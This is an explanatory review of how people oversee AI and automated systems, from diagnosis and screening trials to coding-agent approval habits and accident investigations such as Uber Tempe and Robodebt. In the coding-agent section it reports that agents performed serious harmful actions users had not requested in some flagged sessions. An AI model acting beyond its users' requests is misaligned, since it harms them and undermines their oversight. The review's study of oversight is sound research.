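Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether 70 American doctors did better when they gave their own answers before or after seeing GPT-4's. They used the same written cases as the earlier trial in which GPT-4 had barely helped doctors, but this time they instructed it to compare its diagnoses with the doctor's, list where they agreed and disagreed, and criticise each one. Doctors scored 75% without AI, 82% if they answered first, and 85% if they saw the AI's answers first. The difference between the last two scores was not statistically significant,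 but on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's answers first scored about nine percentage points higher than those who answered first.

GPT-4 alone scored 87%, so deferring to it usually helped, unlike deferring to the failing heart-sound AI. The gain for doctors who answered first may also come partly from looking at the case a second time, because the 75% comes from their own first answers. After these doctors consulted the AI, their score for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of their 146 cases and fell in 12.

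The doctors also influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases where the doctor had gone first, compared with 3% where the AI had gone first. Such agreement partly reflects the doctor's own diagnoses, so it is not independent confirmation of them. Designers could avoid this by having the AI finish its list before it receives the doctor's.

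### Displayed confidence

A confidence figure can show people which answers most need checking. Suppose an AI gives 95% confidence on 80 answers and 60% on another 20, and these figures are accurate. It will make about four mistakes among the 80 and eight among the 20, so a person can find about two-thirds of the mistakes by checking only the 20 doubtful answers, a fifth of the total.

Showing people a model's confidence only works if the figures are accurate, and often they are not. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their model's confidence before they could use it. They found that people did no better with explanations and a confidence figure than with the figure alone, but they couldn't measure how much the figure itself helped, because no group saw the AI's recommendations without it. Marusich and colleagues, however, cite an earlier experiment of their own in which people made more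 accurate decisions when they saw how uncertain a prediction was than when they saw the prediction alone.

The AI's average accuracy is less useful, since it is the same for every case and may be out of date, as the 96% was in the heart-sound study. The wording of the figure also matters. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute described an AI's record in a medical task to people as either its accuracy or its risk of error. They found that emphasising the risk of error protected people better from the AI's bias.

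*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) followed up the same team's Pakistani trial of wrong ChatGPT advice by testing a warning for individual cases. Seventy-two doctors with AI training received six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of them contained planted serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each piece of advice, a rating and a traffic light based on the judgements of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9).

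This is one of the more encouraging results, since the earlier trial found that doctors with similar training still followed wrong advice. But the researchers tested the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so we can't tell which one helped. Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to catch. If ChatGPT makes a mistake that wasn't planted and that most models share, the light may be green.

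### Prediction sets

People find it hard to judge when to trust an AI, and a prediction set removes most of the need for that judgement. The system gives a list of likely answers, and the person has to choose from it. Developers set the cut-off for including an answer so that the lists contain the right one in, say, 95% of past cases with known answers. Lists for new cases of the same kind will then contain the right answer about 95% of the time. The system gives a longer list when its prediction is less certain.

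Suppose a person can identify 80% of the animals in a set of blurred photographs. If she must instead choose from a list that contains the right animal 95% of the time, and she picks it 92% of the time when it is there, she will get 87% right. A longer list would include the right animal more often but also give her more wrong ones to choose from.

In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2024), Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez report an experiment in which 2,751 people answered questions with the help of a list of possible answers predicted by an AI system. People were more accurate when they had to choose from the list than when they could also give other answers. Apparently, those who could give other answers often replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

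But a person who knows the right answer can't choose it if the list leaves it out. Straitouri and colleagues later studied this harm and found that designers could make it rarer only by giving up some accuracy. A doctor who isn't allowed to enter the diagnosis she believes in also loses some of the control that human-centred AI is supposed to protect. The 95% figure holds only while new cases resemble the old ones, so a system that begins to fail, as the heart-sound AI did, could exclude right answers much more often without anyone knowing.

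### The case for both sides

An AI that gives evidence for only one answer gives its user no reason to consider the alternatives. Bansal and colleagues tested one design in which the AI also highlighted evidence for its second choice when its confidence was low. People then agreed with its low-confidence answers less often, but they were no more accurate overall, since doubting the AI helped only if they also found the right answer themselves.

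In a study first released in 2023, Chenglei Si and colleagues had 80 people check factual claims. People who saw a language model's explanations relied on them too much when they were wrong. Showing arguments both for and against a claim reduced this overreliance, but people still did no better than with a search engine.

Debate goes further by letting each side answer the other's points. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had people judge answers to questions about long stories they had not read. The judges were right 84% of the time when two people who had read the story argued for opposite answers and quoted from it, compared with 74% when a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. The debaters were people, and an AI might argue better or worse. Debate also had an advantage that Bansal's highlights lacked, because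 the judges could not see the text and each debater had a reason to quote the passage the other had left out.

### Dividing the work

If the person and the AI handle different cases or different parts of a task, neither has to judge the other's answers. The 2026 meta-analysis found larger gains in experiments that divided the work, but couldn't show that dividing the work caused them.

In a 2022 paper, *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Andreas Fügener and colleagues tested ways of dividing work between people and an AI. Both classified images, and the AI was more accurate. When the AI passed the images it was unsure of to a person, the two together did better than the AI alone, even if the person was not very good at the task. When people chose which images to pass to the AI, they gained nothing. They were willing to use it, but they did not know which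 images they would get wrong. This supports the theory of learning to defer and weakens the case for always letting the person decide when to use the AI.

The three-paragraph design by Irons and colleagues divides the work by stage, with the software finding the evidence and the person judging it. They connect their result to human factors research on stages of automation. But people who saw the short extracts rejected more right answers, perhaps because the extracts sometimes left out something they needed.

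### Costs and lasting effects

The designs that helped were mostly of two kinds. Some gave people something outside the AI's own argument to compare with its answer, such as source passages or ratings from other models. Others, such as prediction sets and delegation by the AI, removed the need for people to decide when to trust the AI.

Many of the remedies take time. A 30-second wait would add two and a half hours to a day with 300 decisions. In Irons's experiment, people who could open the whole article took nearly twice as long per answer as those who read an AI explanation, and reported a higher workload.

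Users also tend to dislike designs that protect them from the AI's mistakes. Buçinca's participants found the forcing designs more complex, and the more they liked and trusted a design, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. Irons's participants rated the AI explanation as more useful than the whole article, although it led them to miss more errors. A company that chose its interface by user ratings could easily pick the one with which users catch the fewest mistakes. But nearly all the doctors in Everett and colleagues' study enjoyed working with the system, and in a 2023 experiment with 196 people, Patrick Hemmer and colleagues found that participants were more accurate and more satisfied when an AI decided which cases to pass to them.

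Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing did more for people who enjoy mental effort, so a procedure that works on average may not help the overseers who most need it.

Very little of this research shows whether the gains last. Bansal's participants spent about 13 minutes on the reviews, Irons's spent about 17 minutes on their articles, and Everett's doctors spent an hour on their cases. After several weeks, people who have to answer first might start entering careless guesses, much as users of coding agents come to approve commands without reading them, and a busy doctor might look only at the traffic light.

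People could keep some of the benefit of an AI after they stop using it if they learned from it along the way. Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina tested this in 2022 with decisions about nutrition. People made better choices when they saw a recommendation with an explanation, but learned nothing from it, even if they had to answer before seeing it. They did learn when the AI gave only an explanation and they had to reach the decision themselves.

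## Trials and observation of systems in use

Hospitals, a child-protection hotline, a criminal court and software companies have used AI for months or years, with trained staff and real consequences. Some studies of these systems are randomised trials. Others compare people before and after the AI was introduced, or count what users did, which leaves more room for other explanations for the results.

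### Breast screening in Sweden

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (a breast X-ray). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or reading with AI.

In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes. The program also marked suspicious areas to help the radiologists. About 90% of the mammograms went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That implies about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, or 45% fewer, close to the 44% reduction the researchers measured. A radiologist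 still looked at every mammogram, including those with low scores.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results. The detection rates below come from an earlier analysis, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises:

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
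|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those diagnosed between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They were the trial's main outcome because they include tumours that the readers missed. Fewer women in the AI group had one (82 against 93), but chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers set out to rule out a rise of more than 20% and narrowly did so, since the data were consistent with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Press summaries such as ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless present the 12% difference as an established reduction.

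The evidence that AI helped radiologists find more cancers is stronger. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had fallen just short of statistical significance, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, but the difference was clear once all the women were included. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found:

*sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)*

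With AI, radiologists found 338 cancers, and another 82 appeared in the next two years. Without it, they found 262, and another 93 appeared. Screening with AI therefore found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared later. Some of the remaining 65 would probably have surfaced after the two years. Others may never have caused any harm, and chance differences between the two groups of women may explain part of the gap. The sensitivity figure includes harmless cancers among those detected. The European panel considers such overdiagnosis unlikely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is reassuring, but results from later screening rounds would be needed to show how many women benefited.

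The trial also took place in one country, with one AI product and fairly experienced radiologists, so a clinic with a different product or less experienced radiologists could get different results.

### Screening gains and laboratory losses

MASAI compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not, and laboratory experiments also show gains on that comparison. This explains much of the apparent conflict between MASAI's results and the laboratory finding that people with AI do worse on average than the better of the two alone. The trial did not test the AI alone, so it could have shown that radiologists do better with AI than without it (augmentation), but not that the two together do better than either alone (synergy).

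In MASAI, radiologists with AI found more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, even though they mostly read alone. One likely reason is that the trial also used the AI's score to assign a second radiologist where one would be most useful, so part of the AI's value didn't depend on anyone judging when to trust it. In a typical laboratory task, the person and the AI answer the same question, and the person has to reconcile the answers.

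Sorting the mammograms also changes what each reader sees. Suppose eight women in 1,000 have cancer, and the AI places seven of them in the highest-risk tenth. About one in 14 mammograms in that tenth will then be from a woman with cancer, which should make cancers easier to spot, since people often miss things they rarely see. The other 900 mammograms contain only one cancer, and their single reader may become careless if they know that the AI rated them low-risk. Such carelessness should have increased interval cancers, but the final results make a large increase unlikely.

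Screening radiologists also have more practice than most experimental participants. They read thousands of mammograms a year and can learn from biopsies whether the women they recalled had cancer. They can discuss a case with colleagues when they are unsure, so one person's mistaken override does not always decide the outcome.

Other screening programmes have used AI as an extra reader. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. This kept the judgements independent, as in the experiments that pooled doctors' and models' diagnoses. A mammogram with an AI risk score above a set level went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. In Germany, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covered 463,094 women. A radiologist who had judged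 a mammogram normal got an alert if the AI had rated it highly suspicious, and these alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

The German programme found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it. But radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each mammogram, so the two sets of mammograms may have differed, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had recorded. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women after the national programme introduced AI, and the share of women with false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. New staff or equipment could have contributed to these changes. The Danish and German results are more believable because they agree with a randomised trial.

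The MASAI trial of breast cancer screening introduced AI sorting of mammograms by risk score and AI marks on suspicious areas together, so it can't show which of them helped. A trial could separate their effects by giving some clinics only the risk scores and others only the marks.

### AI drafts of heart scan reports

The sonographer who performs an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, often drafts a report that a cardiologist then corrects and signs. Researchers at Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, tested whether AI could write the draft. The trial's public registration, *AI ECHO INSIGHT RCT for Automated Echo Reporting*, describes a blinded, randomised comparison on historical scans, in which cardiologists wrote the report themselves or started from a draft by a sonographer or by the AI.

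The researchers presented their results in November 2026. Cardiologists made substantial changes to 50.6% of the AI's drafts and 49.7% of those by people (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI may help cardiologists review echocardiogram reports faster*). These rates may include small changes, because changing any one of 15 measures by a single grade could count as substantial. The cardiologists couldn't tell which drafts came from the AI (Buzby, 2026, *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time*), so prejudice for or against AI can't explain the similar rates.

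AI drafts save cardiologists less time than the headlines suggest. Cardiologists took 4.6 minutes to finish a report from an AI draft and 8.5 minutes to write one from scratch. Rigved Tadwalkar, a cardiologist who was not involved in the study, told Medical News Today that the fairer comparison is with a sonographer's draft. Cardiologists took 282 seconds to review a sonographer's draft and 274 seconds to review the AI's, a difference that would save a cardiologist less than seven minutes over 50 scans. A hospital might gain more from the time that sonographers no longer spend on drafts.

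The number of corrections is also a poor measure of accuracy. If a cardiologist doesn't notice that a draft understates how narrow a heart valve is, the draft counts as accurate. An overseer who corrected nothing would make any AI appear accurate. Reports that began with an AI draft agreed more closely with the original reports on the same scans, but the original reports could also have been wrong.

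Tadwalkar pointed out that the AI did better on the heart's pumping function and worse on aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. Underestimating the stenosis could delay an operation that a patient needs, but the overall correction rate gives the correction of such an error the same weight as a trivial change.

AI ECHO INSIGHT used historical scans, so no patient's treatment depended on the cardiologists' answers. The researchers could therefore have planted serious errors in some drafts and counted how many the cardiologists corrected, which would have measured oversight more directly.

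### Colonoscopy after doctors had grown used to AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen, and in randomised trials doctors have generally found more adenomas with its help. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied how well doctors who were used to this help performed without it.

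Four Polish centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 and then performed some colonoscopies with it and some without. Budzyń's team compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Patients | Patients in whom doctors found an adenoma |
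|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, procedures without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, procedures with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by six percentage points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for recorded differences between patients. They suggested that doctors who get used to the AI's marks become less attentive without them.

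A before-and-after comparison can't rule out that something else changed. The centres performed 795 of these colonoscopies in the first three months and 1,382 in the next three, so the doctors may have been more hurried or tired in the second period. The second group of patients may also have had fewer adenomas, for reasons the records didn't capture.

The results with AI are a further reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used AI, down from 28.4% before they had it. If AI usually helps, as the randomised trials indicate, a heavier workload or a different mix of patients probably explains part of the decline. The doctors' own searching may also have deteriorated so much that AI made up for only half of the loss.

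Even if AI caused the whole decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget something one has done 2,000 times. They may have got into the habit of waiting for a mark on the screen, which could disappear after a few weeks without AI. A loss of skill would last longer and need retraining. To distinguish habit from lost skill, researchers could give AI to a random half of a group of clinics, then have every doctor work without it for a month. If detection recovered during that month, habit would be the better explanation.

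### Faulty risk scores in child protection

Screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, software has given them a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the county will later remove the child from home. For the highest scores, the county investigates by default, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to decide against it.

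For some time, a technical fault made the software miscalculate part of its data and display some scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova worked out the correct scores. They found that screeners took the displayed scores into account but were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

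The radiologists and doctors who were shown planted errors in experiments did much worse than the screeners. One likely reason is that the screeners had evidence besides the score. They heard the caller's account and could look up the family in county records, so a low score for a family with a worrying history would look odd. The radiologists who judged mammograms had only the image and the AI's opinion. This fits the experiments in which people caught more errors when they could compare an AI's answer with something outside its argument.

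Screeners may also correct for problems in a score that the software has calculated properly. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues reported in 2022 that following Allegheny County's tool alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for reports about Black and white children. The gap in the screeners' actual decisions was 9%.

Neither study shows that the screeners protected more children. Even the correct score is only a prediction, and nobody knows what the county would have found in the families it didn't investigate. The fault also depended on what was in a family's records rather than on chance, so the families with wrong scores may have differed from the others in ways that also affected the screeners' decisions.

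### Risk scores in a Wisconsin court

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023), Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial in first court hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to require cash bail or release an arrested person on a signature. In a random selection of cases, the judge also received scores from the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to predict whether the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime.

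Across 1,891 cases, the scores had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on what the arrested people did afterwards. The scores seemed to make decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men whom they classed as risky, but these subgroup effects are less certain.

Such a study faces the same difficulty as the one on child protection, because if a judge keeps someone in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime. Researchers can get around this by choosing at random which cases come with scores. Suppose ten out of every 100 arrested people would commit a crime if released. This number should be about the same in both groups because the cases were assigned at random. If judges without scores release six of the ten and judges with scores release four, the scores led judges to hold two more of them. Researchers can find this difference by counting only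 the crimes committed by people who were released. The same reasoning works for people who would not have committed a crime.

Eli Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues found in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024) that AI scores did not make judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate. Following the scores alone would generally have been less accurate than leaving the decisions to the judges.

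In laboratory experiments, people usually benefit from AI that performs worse than they do. The court may be different because the scores gave judges little new information. A judge can already see a person's age and record, whereas a second look at a mammogram can reveal a tumour that the first reader missed.

### How people use coding agents

Companies that sell coding agents can see how millions of people supervise them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used such records to compare beginners with experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working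 until it stops.)

Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action (in the loop) to watching and stepping in when necessary (on the loop). But users who have turned off approval requests can stop the agent mid-task only by interrupting it, so we would expect more interruptions even if they watch no more closely than before. People who dislike working with the agent also tend to give up long before their 750th session, so the experienced users are a selected group.

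Users interrupted the agent for several reasons, not only to correct mistakes. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. The agent also supervises itself to some extent. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it, though Anthropic can't say whether it asked at the right moments.

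Among companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared to be irreversible. A model classified each action on its own, without seeing the customer's whole system, so it could have missed a person who checks the work later.

By mid-2026, many Claude Code users had stopped reviewing commands altogether. Anthropic reported that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, when it announced that the tool's automatic check would become the default. Many of these rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests turned off. Participants in the laboratory experiments on approval fatigue had to keep answering requests, whereas people in ordinary use can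 also turn them off.

Anthropic also compared sessions in which users approved commands by hand with sessions that used the automatic check. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manual ones contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the automatic ones. Users chose which method to use, so the difference may reflect the kind of work they were doing. If people approve commands by hand when they work on a live customer database and use the automatic check for small experiments, the manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if both methods were equally good. Anthropic sets the default for new users, so it could settle the question by assigning the two methods at random. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

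### Company figures on reviewing AI-written code

At the largest AI companies, reviewing code written by AI is now an ordinary part of a developer's job. Google said in 2026 that AI generates 75% of its new code and that developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The share was 25% in October 2024. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

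Anthropic's figures suggest how hard careful code review has become. The company said in a securities filing, which Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026), that its engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If an engineer spent ten minutes a day rereading their own code in 2024, they would now need seven and a half hours to review their daily output with the same care. Some of the new code may need little reading, and other programs can check part of it. Unless that makes up the difference, engineers must be reading each line less carefully or not at all.

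These figures measure how much people take part. To judge whether the review works, we would need to know how many faults the reviewers find and how many reach users. A drop in interventions is equally hard to interpret. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per Claude Code session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent probably needed less help, but staff would also have intervened less if they had stopped paying attention.

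### Three months as an overseer

Overseers' opinions of their job may affect how well they do it, but usage records can't show those opinions. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course in Germany for three months. The course's 159 students could work through exercises with an AI learning assistant. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to read at least five of the students' conversations with the assistant a week and write feedback on how it had behaved.

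The tutors had plenty of freedom and found the workload manageable, but they were bored. One said the reviews were "like a chore". Like the clerk who never learns which borrowers repaid, they also couldn't tell whether their feedback had any effect. For most of the term it had none, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before letting it change what students saw.

In week nine, the researchers changed the interface in five ways. They also used the tutors' feedback to revise the assistant's instructions, telling it to explain context more briefly and reveal less in its hints.

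| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing which conversations to review | Tutors could pick more interesting ones and valued the control |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Tutors felt more like a community |
| Comments on each tutor's feedback | Tutors found them useful but too infrequent |
| Messages to students | Tutors could respond to specific problems, but students couldn't reply |
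| A list of conversations saved for later | Tutors had little need for it, though one used it to bring cases to colleagues |
| One revision of the assistant | Tutors saw more point in the work and wanted regular revisions |

Most tutors reported more mastery of the task afterwards, but they still didn't know whether their individual feedback made a difference. All but one rated their connection to other people the same as before or lower, despite the praise for the sharing page. Faas and colleagues suggest that the page may have made tutors notice what the job had been missing. With eight people, no comparison group and only about three weeks of use at the end of a busy term, these ratings are weak evidence either way. The researchers also didn't measure whether the tutors caught more of the assistant's errors, so the tutors may have enjoyed reviewing more without doing it better.

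The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do. Some conversations called for a hint and others for a fuller explanation, and one tutor noticed having criticised the assistant for opposite things in different conversations. The tutors asked for a common standard. An interface can show overseers where they disagree, but Faas and colleagues argue that the teaching team, or whoever else is responsible for the assistant, has to decide which behaviour is right. Laboratory experiments seldom have this problem, because the experimenters choose questions with known answers.

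## Accident and failure investigations

Accident investigators know how a case ended and work backwards, asking who could have prevented the harm and how much time those people had to act. They can also obtain company records and recordings that researchers rarely see.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 44 miles an hour. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the car's operator, sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The car hit Herzberg and killed her.

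The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. For the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), investigators used the car's data and cameras to reconstruct the last six seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Car's software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected Herzberg | Looks down |
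| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle that will stay out of the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, with no room left to steer around her, and holds off braking | Looks up about a second before impact |
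| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the operator takes over | Turns the wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber's engineers programmed the software to wait one second before braking hard in an emergency, because they feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator, Vasquez, got no alert when this second began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent a collision, not if it could merely make one less severe. Uber also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, which left Vasquez as the only safeguard. It did so partly because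 the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.

Vasquez had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time to prevent the crash. The show began before the car reached a public road, so a decline in vigilance during the drive can't explain the distraction. The NTSB attributed it to complacency, which grows when a machine seldom fails. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving.

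Uber had done little to prevent this. About five months earlier, it had stopped putting a second operator in each car. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the company's phone rules. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked the recordings of Vasquez.

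The NTSB looks for causes and does not assign legal blame. It named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of protection against complacency, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to claim back supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The scheme removed most of the officials who had checked for errors and left the people harmed by the errors to catch them, whereas in Tempe the company had left one person to do so. Robodebt's central calculation was simple division, not AI, but the scheme raises the same questions about oversight.

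A Royal Commission investigated the Robodebt scheme and reported in July 2023. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces much of the report's overview. The department compared the income people had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed and the person did not explain why, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year.

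The law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight. Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her employer reports $13,000 for the year. The system would spread this over 26 fortnights and treat her as having earned $500 in each, including those when she had no income. It could then demand that she repay benefits to which she had been entitled.

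Before Robodebt, officials reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. An officer would read the file, contact the person and, if necessary, require the employer to provide details. By late 2016, the department was sending 20,000 letters a week and expected to process most cases without an official. People had to go online and disprove the employer's figure, or the system would raise a debt and could add a 10% penalty.

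Many people could not do this. Some debts were about five years old, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Staff had left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Some letters went to old addresses. Some people who did receive them confirmed that the annual figure was right, without knowing that the system would average it. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

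On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this is roughly level 6, where a person has limited time to veto a decision before the computer acts. But the scale does not specify who that person is. An official with a file and legal powers could check a debt properly, but a former student who had moved house might not know there was anything to check, and the system went ahead if she did not respond.

Other overseers found the error but did not stop the scheme. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, tribunal members rejected income averaging in many individual cases, but the department kept using it. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme's legality, the welfare policy department first provided advice that supported averaging and withheld its lawyers' earlier warning that averaging might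 not be lawful. After the Ombudsman pressed for more, officials handed over the warning with an untrue explanation of how they had dealt with it.

The Royal Commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". It criticised the people who designed and defended the scheme, including those who had left income averaging out of the proposal to Cabinet and falsely said that the way the government assessed income would not change.

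### Two Airbus flights

Investigators sometimes examine cases in which overseers prevented a disaster. In October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose-down and dropped about 650 feet. One of its three air-data units had been sending false readings, and the flight computers had reacted to them. The captain pulled back on his control stick and recovered, and did the same when the aircraft pitched down again a few minutes later. The crew could not identify the fault, so they diverted to the nearest suitable airport. More than 100 people were injured, but nobody died. In its final report in 2011, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau blamed a flaw in how the computers handled such readings and praised the crew's judgement.

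The following year, another A330, Air France Flight 447, crashed into the Atlantic and killed all 228 people on board. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the aircraft. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, which is called a stall. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but by then the nose was so high that the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, so the right action seemed to make things worse. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

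The Air France pilots had much more time than the Qantas captain, who had to react within seconds. He probably succeeded partly because the nose dropped unmistakably and his instinct to pull up was correct. The Air France pilots followed the same instinct when it was wrong, and the warnings reinforced their mistake. An overseer's chances of success depend on what the machine shows as well as on how long there is to act.

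The UK AI Security Institute's report on its July 2026 testing gives a more recent example, in which a human reviewer refused a harmful change.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish uses the Air France crash to explain what she calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

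Her other main example is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But a relief valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct display of the water level, which the operators needed to know. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

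Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while its screen indicated that it had delivered no dose. The press blamed the computer. Elish suggests the press did so because the operators could not see the fault, and because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced them to the manufacturer.

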